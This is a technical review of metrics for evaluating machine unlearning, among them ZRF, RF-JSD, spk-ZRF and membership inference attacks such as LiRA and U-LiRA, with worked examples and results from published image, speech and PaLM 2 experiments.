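The weight-filtering paper marks ZRF with an upward arrow, meaning higher is better, and treats scores at or above the retrained model's as further evidence that the method unlearns properly. By that standard, the 30-point overshoot on MNIST counts in the method's favour, even though the masked network's accuracy on the digits it was meant to keep fell from 99.6% to 73.2%.

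*A Comparative Study of Machine Unlearning Techniques* recommends aiming for the retrained model's value on membership inference, but treats ZRF values near 1 as effective forgetting. In discussing random deletion from a Vision Transformer, it then concludes that retraining from scratch "fail[s] to achieve unlearning". Retraining without the data defines successful unlearning, so any interpretation of the scores in which retraining fails must be wrong.

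The study's text results are of little use for judging forgetting, because there was probably an error in calculating the ZRF scores. The researchers fine-tuned MARBERT, an Arabic language model, to predict the ratings of hotel reviews, then deleted one of the five ratings at a time. The original model's ZRF score was 1.00 every time, while the retrained models scored between 0.89 and 0.99. A score of 1.00 would mean that a trained classifier's outputs were practically identical to an untrained network's.

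ZRF guards against models that merely give wrong or random outputs on deleted items only if the evaluator aims for an intermediate score. If the evaluator treats 1 as the best score, random output is the ideal. Xu's survey (2024), *Machine Unlearning for Traditional Models and Large Language Models*, lists this protection as an advantage of ZRF but omits the condition. Xu also notes controversy over how well the score suits some unlearning methods, especially for language models.

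### RF-JSD: comparing with the original model on unseen data

Spartalis and colleagues proposed a replacement for ZRF, the Retrain-Free Jensen-Shannon Divergence (RF-JSD), alongside their own unlearning method, LoTUS. RF-JSD compares the unlearned model's outputs on deleted photographs with the original model's outputs on photographs it has never seen, so it doesn't need an untrained network.

The calculation goes class by class. For the cats, the evaluator averages the unlearned model's outputs over all the deleted cat photographs, giving one list of probabilities, P. The evaluator then averages the original model's outputs over a set of unseen cat photographs, giving a second list, Q. After doing this for all k classes, the evaluator takes the JS divergence between each pair of lists and averages the results:

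RF-JSD = (1/k) × [JS(P₁,Q₁) + JS(P₂,Q₂) + … + JS(Pₖ,Qₖ)].

A lower score is better, and the target is zero for every model and dataset. This removes the main source of misreadings, because a model with random outputs now scores badly.

Spartalis and colleagues checked RF-JSD against the divergence from a retrained model. Across ten combinations of network, dataset and forget-set size, the correlation ranged from 0.84 to 0.99, with a mean of 0.92. The published significance levels suggest that each correlation rests on nine points, one for each unlearning method. With so few points, one very poor method can make a correlation look strong. Still, the correlation was high in all ten settings, and no comparable evidence supports ZRF.

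A strong correlation shows that RF-JSD ranks methods much as a comparison with a retrained model does, but not that a retrained model would score zero. The deleted and unseen photographs are different pictures, so a model's average outputs on them will differ somewhat by chance, especially when there are few per class.

The largest experiment deleted 5,000 images from a Vision Transformer trained on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, so only about five images were deleted per class. The original model scored 1.22 (in units of 0.0001, where lower is better), beating eight of the nine unlearning methods. Only LoTUS did better, with 1.11. The other methods may have made matters worse, since several made the model more accurate on its training data and so perhaps more confident. Or the original may already have been close to the lowest score that such small samples allow. The experiment has no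 retrained model for comparison, so we can't tell which explanation is right.

#### What averaging by class hides

Averaging is necessary because the deleted and unseen photographs don't come in pairs and can't be compared one by one. But an average can be right even when every individual answer is wrong.

Suppose the company deletes 100 cat photographs, and the original model's average output on unseen cats is 0.7 for "cat" and 0.3 for "dog". An unlearned model that is completely certain of "cat" for 70 of the deleted photographs and completely certain of "dog" for the other 30 has the same average. Its RF-JSD for cats is zero. If a retrained model would have given 0.7 and 0.3 on every photograph, the average divergence photograph by photograph would be

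0.7 × 0.117 + 0.3 × 0.342 ≈ 0.18.

The model has kept all its confidence on 70 photographs and is conspicuously wrong on 30, and the score can't detect either problem.

#### Which objections it answers

RF-JSD deals well with the objection to the untrained network. Its reference is a trained model, which already knows what cats look like.

The score still relies on unseen photographs resembling the deleted ones. Comparing class by class corrects for different numbers of cats and trucks in the two sets, and the correlations were still 0.93 and 0.88 on MUFAC, where the forget and unseen sets have different class proportions. But it would not help if the company deleted every Siamese cat, for the same reason as with the Boeings. The score fails when a whole class is deleted. The original model confidently labels unseen cats as cats, while a model retrained without cats never does, so the retrained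 model would score badly and the untouched original would score well. Spartalis and colleagues say their reasoning covers only deletions that leave other examples of each class in the retain set.

The training objective and the score also still overlap, though less. LoTUS makes the model less confident on the forget set until its accuracy there matches the original model's accuracy on unseen data. RF-JSD then compares the model's outputs on the forget set with the original model's outputs on unseen data. LoTUS uses accuracy and RF-JSD uses average probabilities, but their reference points are much the same, and RF-JSD ranks LoTUS first on ImageNet.

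A filter can still get a perfect RF-JSD score of zero without changing any of the model's weights. For each listed cat photograph, it would return the original model's average output on unseen cats, which would make P and Q identical.

### spk-ZRF: how random is a synthetic voice?

The second revision is for speech. VoiceBox is a system that reads text aloud in any voice after hearing a few seconds of it. In *Do Not Mimic My Voice*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) wanted it to stop imitating particular people while still speaking clearly. Plain ZRF does not suit this goal because an untrained network would randomise the words along with the voice.

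The spk-ZRF score is meant to isolate the voice. For each test sentence, the evaluator makes two recordings. The unlearned model reads the sentence given a sample of the forgotten speaker's voice, and the original model reads it with no voice sample, which makes it speak in a random voice. A speaker-recognition network turns each recording into a list of numbers describing the voice, and the softmax function rescales each list to add up to one. The score is one minus the JS divergence between the two lists, averaged across the test sentences.

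Kim and colleagues tried to make the system forget ten speakers. On these speakers, the spk-ZRF score rose only slightly, from 0.846 for the original model to 0.871 with their best method, Teacher-Guided Unlearning. A separate measure of how closely the output resembled the speaker's voice fell from 0.708 to 0.169, so the method clearly stopped the imitation. The unlearned model's spk-ZRF score was 0.857 on voices it still copied well, only 0.014 below its score on voices it no longer copied.

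The score is also a flawed measure of randomness, because it compares each output with a random voice but never compares the outputs with one another. If a model always answered in a single bland voice, in the middle of all the random ones, its average divergence from them would be no larger than that of a model whose voice really varied. This follows from the convexity of the JS divergence, provided the reference voices are independent of the model's. Kim and colleagues wanted to catch models that settle into a fixed style, but the score would miss a fixed style of this kind. A truly random voice would also score below 1, because two random voices usually differ.

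A working speech model given no voice sample is a much better reference than an untrained network, and the score needs no test set to supply a target. The other two objections still apply. Teacher-Guided Unlearning trains the model to reproduce speech generated without a voice sample, and the score also uses such speech as its reference. And a filter that recognised the ten speakers and discarded their voice samples would produce the desired behaviour without changing the model's weights.

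More fundamentally, spk-ZRF does not test whether training data has lost its influence. A model retrained without the ten speakers scored 0.846, the same as the original, and still copied their voices almost as well, because VoiceBox can imitate voices it was not trained on. Kim and colleagues also applied their method to a speaker who was not in the training data, and the resemblance fell from 0.678 to 0.186 even though there was no influence to remove. The method trains the model not to copy a voice on request, which is different from forgetting data, though it may well be what the speaker wants.

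### The case for keeping ZRF

ZRF is still cheap, and for a model that is too large to retrain, a rough check may be better than none.

The ZRF score is most defensible as a check for models that still answer with their original confidence. Suppose the original model scores 0.49 on the deleted photographs and 0.56 on new photographs of the same kinds. The gap suggests that training on the deleted photographs made the model more confident about them. If the score on the deleted photographs is still 0.49 after unlearning, the unlearning method has probably failed to remove that effect.

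An unchanged ZRF score suggests that forgetting failed only if removing the data should change the score noticeably, as it did in the activity data. In the ResNet-18 random deletion test, retraining barely changed the score, so an unchanged score there would be very weak evidence of failure.

An evaluator could get much the same warning by comparing the average probability of the model's top class on deleted and new photographs. Calculating this average doesn't require an untrained network or depend on the base of a logarithm, and readers are unlikely to assume that its ideal value is 1.

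## Simple membership inference attacks and the scores made from them

A membership inference attack guesses, for each photograph, whether it was in the model's training data. This goes one step beyond comparing the model's confidence on deleted and new photographs. Researchers call examples in the training data members and all others non-members.

### The guessing game

Hayes and colleagues define membership inference on an unlearned model as a game between a challenger and an adversary. For the company's classifier it would go like this:

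1. The challenger trains a model on all 50,000 photographs and applies an unlearning method to the 1,000 in the forget set.
2. The challenger flips a fair coin. On heads, the challenger picks one of the deleted photographs. On tails, the challenger picks a new photograph from the same source.
3. The adversary receives the photograph and the unlearned model, and guesses which way the coin fell. The adversary knows the training and unlearning methods and can obtain more photographs from the same source.

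Random guessing wins half the time. If the challenger had retrained from scratch and the forget set were a random sample, the deleted photographs would be like other new photographs to the model, and no strategy would win more than half the games in the long run. Winning more often than that means the model responds differently to deleted photographs than to new ones.

The ordinary privacy version of the game has no unlearning step, and the adversary has to tell training photographs from new ones. Researchers designed most simple attacks for that version, which causes some of the problems below.

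An adversary can guess better than chance whether an example was in the training data because networks usually fit their training data better than new data. *A Full-Pipeline Framework for Evaluating Membership Inference Attacks in Machine Learning* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100 that classified 99.98% of its training photographs correctly but only 62.34% of new ones. Its average loss was 0.0054 on the training set and 1.68 on the new photographs. The loss is minus the natural logarithm of the model's confidence in the correct class, so these averages correspond to confidences of about 99.5% and 19%.

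Their best attack was right 82% of the time on that network. On a CIFAR-10 network, where the gap between training and test accuracy was 11 percentage points instead of 38, the best attack was right 66% of the time. When they deliberately mislabelled 10% of the CIFAR-100 training photographs, the gap widened to about 50 points and the best attack reached 87%, presumably because a network can fit a wrong label only by memorising the example.

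### Thresholds and shadow models

The simplest attack classifies a photograph as a member if the model's loss on it is below a threshold, such as 0.105, which corresponds to a confidence of 90%. Other versions replace the loss with the confidence or with the entropy of the output, which measures how widely the model spreads its probability over the classes.

An auditor inside the company knows which photographs were in the training data and can pick the threshold that best separates those photographs from the rest, while an outsider has to estimate it. For Chen and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network, a confidence attack was right 66% of the time with the best threshold and 61% with an estimated one.

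An outsider can make that estimate with shadow models, which Reza Shokri and colleagues introduced for classifiers in 2017. Hayes and colleagues describe the procedure. The attacker collects photographs similar to the company's and trains several networks of the same design as the company's model on parts of the collection. The attacker knows which photographs each of these shadow models trained on, and records their class probabilities on members and non-members. The attacker then trains a smaller classifier to tell the two kinds of output apart. To attack the company's model, the attacker runs a photograph through it and passes the output to this attack classifier.

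Some early unlearning papers used this attack unchanged. They split the training data in half, trained the model under test on one half before applying unlearning to it, and trained the shadow models on the other half. But the shadow models never went through unlearning, so the attack classifier learns only how outputs on training photographs differ from outputs on new ones. A model's outputs on a photograph it has unlearned may resemble neither.

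These are population attacks, which apply one rule to every photograph. A model may give a confidence of 0.99 to a clear picture of a truck it has never seen, but only 0.8 to an odd picture of a cat it trained on. No single threshold classifies both correctly. Per-example attacks, including those based on likelihood ratios, avoid this by building a separate rule for each photograph.

### Accuracy, AUC and low false-positive rates

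Suppose an auditor tests a confidence attack on ten photographs:

| | Model's confidence in the correct class |
|---|---|
| Five members | 0.99, 0.97, 0.95, 0.90, 0.70 |
| Five non-members | 0.96, 0.92, 0.80, 0.60, 0.40 |

Accuracy is the share of guesses that are correct. With a threshold of 0.85, the attack correctly identifies four of the five members and three of the five non-members, so its accuracy is 70%. Evaluators normally use equal numbers of members and non-members, so that random guessing would have an expected accuracy of 50%.

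The area under the curve (AUC) is the probability that a randomly chosen member has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen non-member, so it doesn't depend on a threshold. The five members and five non-members form 25 pairs, and the member has the higher confidence in 19 of them, so the AUC is 19/25 = 0.76. Guessing gives 0.5. The curve plots the true-positive rate (the share of members that the attack identifies) against the false-positive rate (the share of non-members that it wrongly classifies as members) as the threshold changes.

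The true-positive rate at a low false-positive rate is the share of members an attack identifies with hardly any false alarms. If the auditor allows no false alarms in this example, the threshold must be above 0.96. Two of the five members pass, so the rate is 40%. Real evaluations often allow a false-positive rate of 0.1%, which requires many non-members because at that rate 1,000 new photographs allow only one false alarm.

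These measures can rank attacks differently. Chen and colleagues give the following results for the CIFAR-100 network, in per cent:

| Attack | Accuracy | True-positive rate at 0.1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence, with a threshold for each class | 81.90 | 8.68 |
| Quantile (predicts a threshold for each photograph) | 80.53 | 0.24 |
| RMIA (compares likelihood ratios) | 75.26 | 9.44 |

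The quantile attack is nearly as accurate as the confidence attack, but when only one in 1,000 non-members may be wrongly flagged, it identifies barely more members than the 0.1% expected from random guessing. RMIA is the least accurate of the three but identifies the most members at that limit, about 94 in 1,000. This rate is probably more relevant than accuracy to the owners of the company's photographs, because it shows how many of them an attacker could identify with some confidence. Most unlearning papers that use simple attacks report accuracy or a similar average.

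### Several scores share the name "MIA"

A column headed "MIA" in an unlearning paper may contain any of several quantities. They differ in which photographs the attack is trained on, which ones it classifies, and what the ideal value is.

#### Telling deleted photographs from new ones

The score closest to the guessing game is the accuracy of an attack that tries to tell the forget set from test photographs. Hayes and colleagues describe a version by SCRUB's designers that needs no shadow models. The evaluator runs the unlearned model on the forget set and on an equal number of test photographs, trains a classifier on half of the outputs, and measures its accuracy on the other half, with a target of 50%.

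Hayes and colleagues used this as their baseline attack on ResNet-18 networks that had each unlearned 200 photographs from one CIFAR-10 class. Before unlearning, the attack's accuracy was over 78%. After unlearning with SCRUB, or with a method that pushes many weights towards zero, it fell below 55%. The same methods look less effective under stronger attacks.

This design has the advantage of training the classifier on the unlearned model's own outputs. If unlearning has made the model's confidence unusually low on deleted photographs, the classifier can learn that low confidence means "deleted". A fixed rule that high confidence means "member" would miss this.

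The result is noisy when the forget set is small. With 200 deleted and 200 test photographs, only 200 of the 400 are left for measuring accuracy, and the standard error is about 3.5 percentage points. A single result of 55% would be weak evidence of a leak. Hayes and colleagues averaged over 5,120 models, but a company with one model can't do that.

#### Classifying the forget set with an attack trained on other data

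Other papers train the attack classifier to distinguish photographs in the retain set from test photographs, then apply it to the forget set. The classifier labels each photograph in the forget set as a member or a non-member, and papers report either the share labelled as members or the share labelled as non-members.

MIA-efficacy is the share that the attack classifies as never trained on. Li, Thuraisingham and Wei (2025), in *MUBox*, a comparison of 23 unlearning methods, define it this way and expect effective unlearning to give a higher value. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Decoupled Distillation to Erase*, report the share that the model may still "memorize", so in their tables lower is better. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, Wang and Sundaram (2025), in *Unlearning Isn't Forgetting*, also use the label "MIA" and mark higher as better. All three papers include an experiment that deletes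 one CIFAR-10 class from a ResNet-18:

| Source | Original model | Retrained model | Better direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, confidence attack | 0.30 | 100 | Higher |
| Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues | 0.02 | 100 | Higher |
| Zhou and colleagues | 99.08 | 0 | Lower |

The results agree almost perfectly, but a reader who read one paper's score in the direction used by another would conclude that retraining had failed completely.

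Scores of 0 and 100 occur because these experiments delete a whole class. For scattered photographs, the right value is usually in between. When Li and colleagues deleted 1,000 random CIFAR-10 photographs and retrained, the MIA-efficacy of the retrained model was between 9.9% and 31.4%, depending on which feature of the output the attack used. The retrained model never trained on those photographs, so these low values reflect the attack's errors, although Li and colleagues take them to mean that retraining "still falls short of reliably classifying the forgetting data as unseen". A good classifier is confident about most new photographs, so a simple attack mistakes them for members. With a random forget set, the MIA-efficacy of a retrained model should roughly equal the share of new photographs that the attack correctly recognises as new.

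Perfect removal can even lower the score. Li and colleagues also deleted the 1,000 training photographs on which the original model had the highest loss. Before any unlearning, an attack based on entropy classified all of them as unseen, although the model had trained on them. After retraining without them, the MIA-efficacy fell from 100% to 60.4%.

#### The gap to a retrained model

These problems are smaller if the evaluator runs the same attack on a retrained model and reports the difference. The target is then a gap of zero, whether the score counts members or non-members. Mirlach, Laguna and Vogt (2026), in *Reference-Guided Machine Unlearning*, argue for the idea behind this target, that deleted data should become indistinguishable from unseen data. Their method moves the model's outputs on deleted photographs towards the original model's average output on held-out photographs with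 the same mix of classes. They look for membership inference results close to a retrained model's.

The gap has drawbacks too. It requires a retrained model, and two models can have the same share of members even when those members are different photographs. It is also uninformative if the attack can't detect the data in the original model. Li and colleagues ran an attack based on modified entropy (a version of entropy that treats confidence in a wrong class as uncertainty) after deleting 1,000 of the 5,000 aeroplane photographs in CIFAR-10. The MIA-efficacy was 100% for both the retrained model and the original, so a method that did nothing would have a gap of zero. An evaluator should therefore first check that the attack separates the original model from the retrained one.

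### The same two models under different scores

Suppose an attack on a retrained model classifies 60% of the company's 1,000 deleted photographs as members. The figure is also 60% for unlearned model A, but only 5% for unlearned model B. Suppose also that the attack classifies 60% of new photographs as members for all three models, which is reasonable if unlearning has not changed how A and B respond to new photographs.

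| | Retrained | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleted photographs classified as members | 60% | 60% | 5% |
| MIA-efficacy | 40% | 40% | 95% |
| Gap to the retrained model, in points | 0 | 0 | 55 |
| Accuracy at telling deleted from new photographs | 50% | 50% | 22.5% |
| Accuracy with the rule reversed | 50% | 50% | 77.5% |

B scores much better on MIA-efficacy, but A has the smaller gap to retraining. On B, the attack classifies 5% of the deleted photographs as members and 40% of the new photographs as non-members, so its accuracy is the average of the two, 22.5%. B would also score better in a paper that treats lower attack accuracy as better.

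But an attacker can reverse the rule and guess that a photograph was deleted whenever the attack classifies it as a non-member. Of the 1,000 deleted photographs and 1,000 new ones, this would flag 950 deleted and 400 new, for an accuracy of 77.5%. The adversary in the guessing game knows the unlearning method, so they could discover the reversal by trying the method on their own model. With model A, reversing the rule gains nothing. Accuracy far below 50%, or an AUC far below 0.5, is therefore as much of a warning as a value far above.

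Some published results closely resemble Model B. In Li and colleagues' experiment with 1,000 of the 5,000 aeroplane photographs, the MIA-efficacy under a confidence attack was 13.7% for the retrained model, 100% for the incompetent-teacher method and 99.3% for SalUn, a method that changes only the weights most relevant to the forget set. Yet both unlearned models still classified more than 99% of the deleted photographs correctly, and their test accuracy stayed close to 93%. They gave the right answer for the deleted photographs, but with unusually low confidence. If their confidence on new aeroplanes is still normal, which the experiment did not measure, an attacker could pick out many of the deleted photographs.

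### How much the score depends on the attack

Li and colleagues' results for 1,000 random deletions show that MIA-efficacy depends heavily on which output feature the attack uses. PGU (projected-gradient unlearning) is another approximate method. All figures are percentages, and all rows except the last give the MIA-efficacy.

| Feature used by the attack | Original | Retrained | Incompetent teacher | PGU | SalUn | Selective Synaptic Dampening |
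|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the answer is correct | 0.0 | 9.9 | 1.3 | 5.3 | 1.4 | 48.0 |
| Confidence | 0.4 | 19.0 | 11.2 | 6.0 | 15.0 | 44.9 |
| Entropy | 1.9 | 23.5 | 22.7 | 7.1 | 17.7 | 19.6 |
| Modified entropy | 11.9 | 31.4 | 30.1 | 16.1 | 40.8 | 46.1 |
| All class probabilities | 0.1 | 26.6 | 10.9 | 1.5 | 7.7 | 58.9 |
| Test accuracy | 93.2 | 92.9 | 92.4 | 92.8 | 92.6 | 50.1 |

Of the three unlearning methods here that preserved test accuracy, PGU is closest to the retrained model when the attack uses correctness, SalUn when it uses confidence, and the incompetent teacher when it uses entropy. A researcher could honestly report only one of these rows, and the choice of row would determine which method looked best.

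Selective Synaptic Dampening has the highest MIA-efficacy in four of the five rows, but its test accuracy is only 50.1%. The damaged model is bad at classifying photographs in general, so the attack wrongly classifies many of the deleted photographs as ones the model was never trained on.

The correctness row adds almost nothing to a count of wrong answers. The attack classifies every photograph the model labels correctly as a member, so the MIA-efficacy equals the model's error rate on the forget set. The retrained model classified 90.1% of the deleted photographs correctly, so its MIA-efficacy is 9.9%. This version of the score has all the weaknesses of forget-set accuracy.

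#### Small changes in the training mix

In *The Right to be Forgotten in Pruning*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2025) studied unlearning in pruned networks, from which developers have removed many of the weights to save computation. They planned to use membership inference as one of their measures, but found the results unstable. They trained the attack classifier on roughly equal numbers of retained and test photographs. When they varied the ratio by up to 5% either way, the score based on correctness jumped to 0 or 1, and they could get any value between 0 and 1 from the scores based on confidence, entropy, modified entropy or class probabilities. This happened for both the original and the retrained models.

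The jump is easy to reproduce on paper. Suppose a heavily pruned network classifies 80% of its training photographs correctly and also 80% of new ones, so that correctness carries no information about membership. An attack classifier that learns from 1,030 retained and 1,000 test photographs will see the following:

- 824 retained and 800 test photographs with correct answers
- 206 retained and 200 test photographs with wrong answers

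Retained photographs outnumber test photographs in both groups, so the best rule for this training mix classifies everything as a member. With 970 retained photographs instead of 1,030, test photographs outnumber retained ones in both groups, and the best rule classifies everything as a non-member. The MIA-efficacy goes from 0 to 1, although neither the model nor the forget set has changed.

If this is what happened in Xiao and colleagues' experiments, their conclusion that membership inference is unreliable for judging unlearning in pruned models is somewhat too broad. The instability arises when the attack has almost no signal. An evaluator can detect this by testing the attack on retained and test photographs it did not learn from, where its accuracy would be close to 50%. The experiments are still a good reason to distrust any MIA-efficacy reported without such a check.

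#### Different attacks, different rankings

Chen and colleagues examined 14 attack variants. In one experiment, they deleted a random 5% of the CIFAR-100 training data and retrained the model. They then had each attack classify the deleted photographs twice, once from the original model's outputs and once from the retrained model's. An ideal attack would classify them all as members the first time and as non-members the second time. Overall accuracy ranged from 50%, no better than guessing, to 88%. The MIA-efficacy, which is the share correctly classified as non-members after retraining, varied widely with the attack, from 20% to 83%, even though retraining had removed the data exactly.

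They also used the attacks to compare SalUn with SFR-on, another approximate method. They trained each attack on a retrained model's outputs for retained and test photographs, then applied it to both unlearned models. They judged the method whose result was closer to the retrained model's to be better. They repeated this after deleting one class and after deleting 5%, 10% and 50% of the data at random.

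With the strongest attacks, SFR-on generally did best in every setting except the 50% deletion, where SalUn did better. But which method did best, and by how much, changed with the attack. Chen and colleagues conclude that researchers should select a suitable attack before they evaluate any unlearning method. Doing so would also stop them from trying several attacks and reporting the one that favours their own method.

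### When the forget set is a whole class

Membership inference is poorly suited to testing class deletion because the attack may detect the class instead of membership. If the company deletes every cat photograph and retrains, the new model's confidence in "cat" is close to zero for all cat photographs. A confidence attack will classify all the deleted photographs as non-members, which gives the perfect scores in the table of the three papers above, but it would do the same for cat photographs that were never in any training data.

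The "hiding" method, which removes only the class's entry from the final layer, would also get an MIA-efficacy of 100%, so a perfect score is no better evidence of removal than zero accuracy.

Attacks that ignore the correct label, such as those based on entropy, can instead classify deleted photographs as members. This happens because a retrained model may confidently put many of them in another class, as with the missing MNIST digits. In Li and colleagues' class-deletion experiment, the retrained model's MIA-efficacy was 100% when the attack used confidence but only 62.4% when it used entropy.

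The score also depends on which photographs the evaluator compares with the deleted ones. If the evaluator compares deleted cats with test photographs from all ten classes, a classifier can separate them by learning how the model responds to cats in general. It could then beat 50% even on a retrained model, which never trained on the deleted photographs. Comparing deleted cats with new cats solves this, but a model that recognised all cats equally well would pass, because the comparison tests whether the model remembers particular photographs. A company that promised to delete the class would also want to know whether the model still recognises cats.

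When Chen and colleagues tested class deletion, they couldn't run the attacks that set a separate threshold for each class, because the data for setting the thresholds contained no examples of the deleted class.

#### An attack designed for deleted classes

Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues based an attack on how retrained models classify images from a class left out of their training data. A ResNet-18 retrained on CIFAR-10 without cars usually classifies cars as trucks. Zhou and colleagues observed something similar in a network that labels the parts of an image. After retraining without dogs, the network labelled dogs as similar animals, such as cats or cows.

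The Class Membership Inference Attack (CMIA) tests whether an unlearned model makes the same substitution. For each remaining class, the evaluator trains a simple classifier on a retrained model's raw score for that class, to separate test photographs of the class from those of the other remaining classes. The evaluator then applies these classifiers to test photographs of cars. The class whose classifier accepts the largest share of cars, in this case trucks, is the nearest neighbour. The evaluator then trains a truck classifier in the same way on the unlearned model's scores and measures the share of cars it accepts. For a good unlearned model, this share should be about the same as for the retrained one.

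The table gives some of their results for deleting single classes from CIFAR-10, in per cent. TREW is their own unlearning method.

| Method | Ordinary MIA score | CMIA |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining | 100 | 95.3 |
| Fine-tuning | 96.5 | 84.8 |
| SalUn | 96.3 | 9.6 |
| SCRUB | 85.0 | 10.2 |
| TREW | 97.7 | 95.8 |

SalUn is within four points of retraining on the ordinary score but more than 85 points away on CMIA. The unlearned model avoids the deleted class's nearest neighbour as well as the deleted class itself, instead of treating the deleted class like that neighbour. Someone who knew how retrained models behave could tell that the company had used an unlearning method. In a separate test, CMIA also worked with a single retrained model and without access to the original training data.

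TREW's good CMIA result is less informative because the method trains the model to shift probability from the deleted class towards similar classes, which is what CMIA measures. A high score therefore shows that TREW achieved its training objective, much as a high ZRF score does for the incompetent-teacher method.

Unlike the original guessing game, CMIA also can't reveal whether a particular photograph was in the training data, because it uses only test photographs of the deleted class. A low score shows that the model responds to the class differently from a retrained model, but not whether the difference comes from knowledge the model kept or from a side effect of the unlearning method.

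## Attacks designed for unlearned models

Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) showed in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* that the single threshold of a population attack can fail badly. On a CIFAR-10 network, a loss threshold was right 60% of the time overall, but only 48% of the time for the 1% of photographs with the lowest loss, which the attack rated most likely to be members.

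The Likelihood Ratio Attack (LiRA) is a per-example attack on ordinary models. Other researchers have since adapted it to unlearned models.

### How LiRA tests one photograph

The attacker needs a large collection of photographs like those in the target model's training data, including the one under test. The attack has four steps:

1. The attacker trains many shadow models on random halves of the collection. About half of the models train on the photograph, and the others do not.
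2. The attacker runs the photograph through every shadow model and rescales each confidence p to ln(p/(1 − p)). This spreads out values that crowd together near 1, so 0.99 becomes 4.6 and 0.999 becomes 6.9.
3. The attacker fits one bell curve (a Gaussian distribution) to the values from models that trained on the photograph, and another to the values from models that did not. Each curve needs only a mean and a variance.
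4. The attacker runs the photograph through the target model, rescales the confidence, and divides the height of the first curve at that value by the height of the second. A high ratio suggests that the photograph was in the training data.

Each photograph is in about half of the training sets, so the same shadow models serve for all of them.

Suppose the curves for one of the company's photographs have means of 4 and 2, which correspond to confidences of about 98% and 88%, and both have a variance of 1. The target model's confidence is 97%, or 3.5 after rescaling. The heights of the two curves are proportional to

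exp(−(3.5 − 4)²/2) ≈ 0.88 and exp(−(3.5 − 2)²/2) ≈ 0.32.

The ratio is about 2.7. If the photograph was equally likely to be in or out of the training data, the probability that it was a member is 0.88/(0.88 + 0.32) ≈ 0.73.

The attack uses a ratio because of the Neyman-Pearson lemma in statistics. For any given false-positive rate, no test finds more members than one that sets a threshold on the ratio of the two likelihoods. But the lemma requires the true distributions over entire models, which nobody can calculate. LiRA replaces them with one number per model and two fitted curves, so it is not guaranteed to be the best possible attack.

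LiRA was still much better than earlier attacks at identifying members confidently. On CIFAR-10, at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the loss threshold found no members. Giving each photograph its own threshold raised the share of members found to 1.7%, adding the rescaling and fitted curves raised it to 5.6%, and also running flipped and shifted copies of the photograph through the model raised it to 8.4%. LiRA's overall accuracy was 63.8%, only about four points better than the loss threshold's.

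### What U-LiRA changes

Like the early shadow-model attacks, LiRA uses shadow models that have never gone through unlearning. Hayes and colleagues therefore developed U-LiRA, building on similar adaptations by other researchers. In U-LiRA, the attacker trains the first group of shadow models on the photograph, as before, and then applies the unlearning method to each of them. The rest of the calculation is the same as in LiRA.

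The change matters most when a method over-forgets, moving the outputs on deleted photographs further from the original model's than retraining would. Suppose the rescaled confidence on a photograph averages 4 for models trained on it, 2 for models that never saw it, and −3 (a confidence of about 5%) for models that have unlearned it, all with a variance of 1. The target model gives −3.

| Attack | Mean of first group | Mean of never-seen group | Ratio at −3 | Guess |
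|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiRA | 4 (trained on) | 2 | 0.000006 | Never seen |
| U-LiRA | −3 (trained on, then unlearned) | 2 | 270,000 | Unlearned |

A value of −3 is five standard deviations below the never-seen mean, so "never seen" fits it very poorly. LiRA still classifies the photograph as never seen, because "trained on" fits even worse and the attack has no third option. An MIA-efficacy score calculated with LiRA would therefore count the photograph as successfully forgotten, although U-LiRA identifies it as unlearned with almost complete certainty.

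If unlearning matched retraining perfectly, the two U-LiRA curves would coincide. The ratio would be 1 whatever the target model's output, and the membership probability would be ½. An evaluator should therefore aim for ½ on every deleted photograph, rather than a value near 0. When the curves have equal variance, the attacker's best accuracy depends only on how many standard deviations separate their means. It is 99% for five standard deviations and 84% for two. To keep it to 55%, an unlearning method has to bring the means within a quarter of a standard deviation for each photograph separately.

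### U-LiRA on image classifiers

To estimate so many curves, Hayes and colleagues trained 256 ResNet-18 networks on random halves of CIFAR-10. They then ran unlearning 40 times on each network, each time on a different set of 200 photographs from one class, for a total of 10,240 runs. Half of the resulting models served as shadow models and half as targets. Every photograph in the class had 128 shadow models that had unlearned it and 128 that had never trained on it.

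The simple attack from the previous section was less than 55% accurate against the best two methods, SCRUB and the method that pushes many weights towards zero. U-LiRA's advantage over guessing was two to three times as large. For instance, if the simple attack was right 54% of the time, U-LiRA would be right 58% to 62% of the time. That is still far below the 78% that both attacks reached before unlearning, so the methods removed much of the signal. The comparison also favoured the simple attack, because it learned from the target model's own outputs, while U-LiRA relied on separate shadow models.

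The unlearning methods rank similarly under both attacks. Hayes and colleagues suggest that an attack that needs little compute may therefore be enough to choose between two methods. However, when Chen and colleagues compared SalUn and SFR-on, which method ranked higher depended on the attack.

The effect of unlearning differs greatly between photographs, which the averages don't show. For each of the 5,000 images in the class, Hayes and colleagues compared the membership probability before and after unlearning, averaged over 100 models. Most methods lowered it for a large share of the images, but every method raised it for some, so a person who asks for deletion may become easier to identify.

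People who never asked for deletion can lose privacy too. NegGrad+, which raises the loss on the forget set while continuing to train on the retain set, made the attack more successful on nearly 70% of the retained images from the same class. SCRUB and the sparsity method did so for over half. This is probably because the extra training on the retain set makes the model fit those images even more closely.

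Results for a single photograph also vary by chance from model to model. Hayes and colleagues made 100 models that had all unlearned the same image and differed only in the order of the training data. U-LiRA's average membership probability for that image was above 0.9, but on ten of the models it wrongly classified the image as never having been in the training data. A company that tests one model and finds that the attack misses a photograph therefore learns little about the unlearning method.

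### U-LiRA on PaLM 2

Hayes and colleagues also attacked PaLM 2, a Google language model. They fine-tuned it on 1,000 ordinary prompts and responses plus 300 of their own: 100 random strings, 100 invented pieces of private information, such as a named person's salary, and 100 false answers. The model memorised all 300. They then unlearned one group at a time, either by raising the model's loss on that group or by training it further on the rest of the data.

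U-LiRA used only ten shadow models of each kind, because even fine-tuning a model of this size takes a lot of compute. It compared losses on the text instead of class confidences. Its accuracy stayed above 80% for the private information and the false answers throughout ten passes of unlearning.

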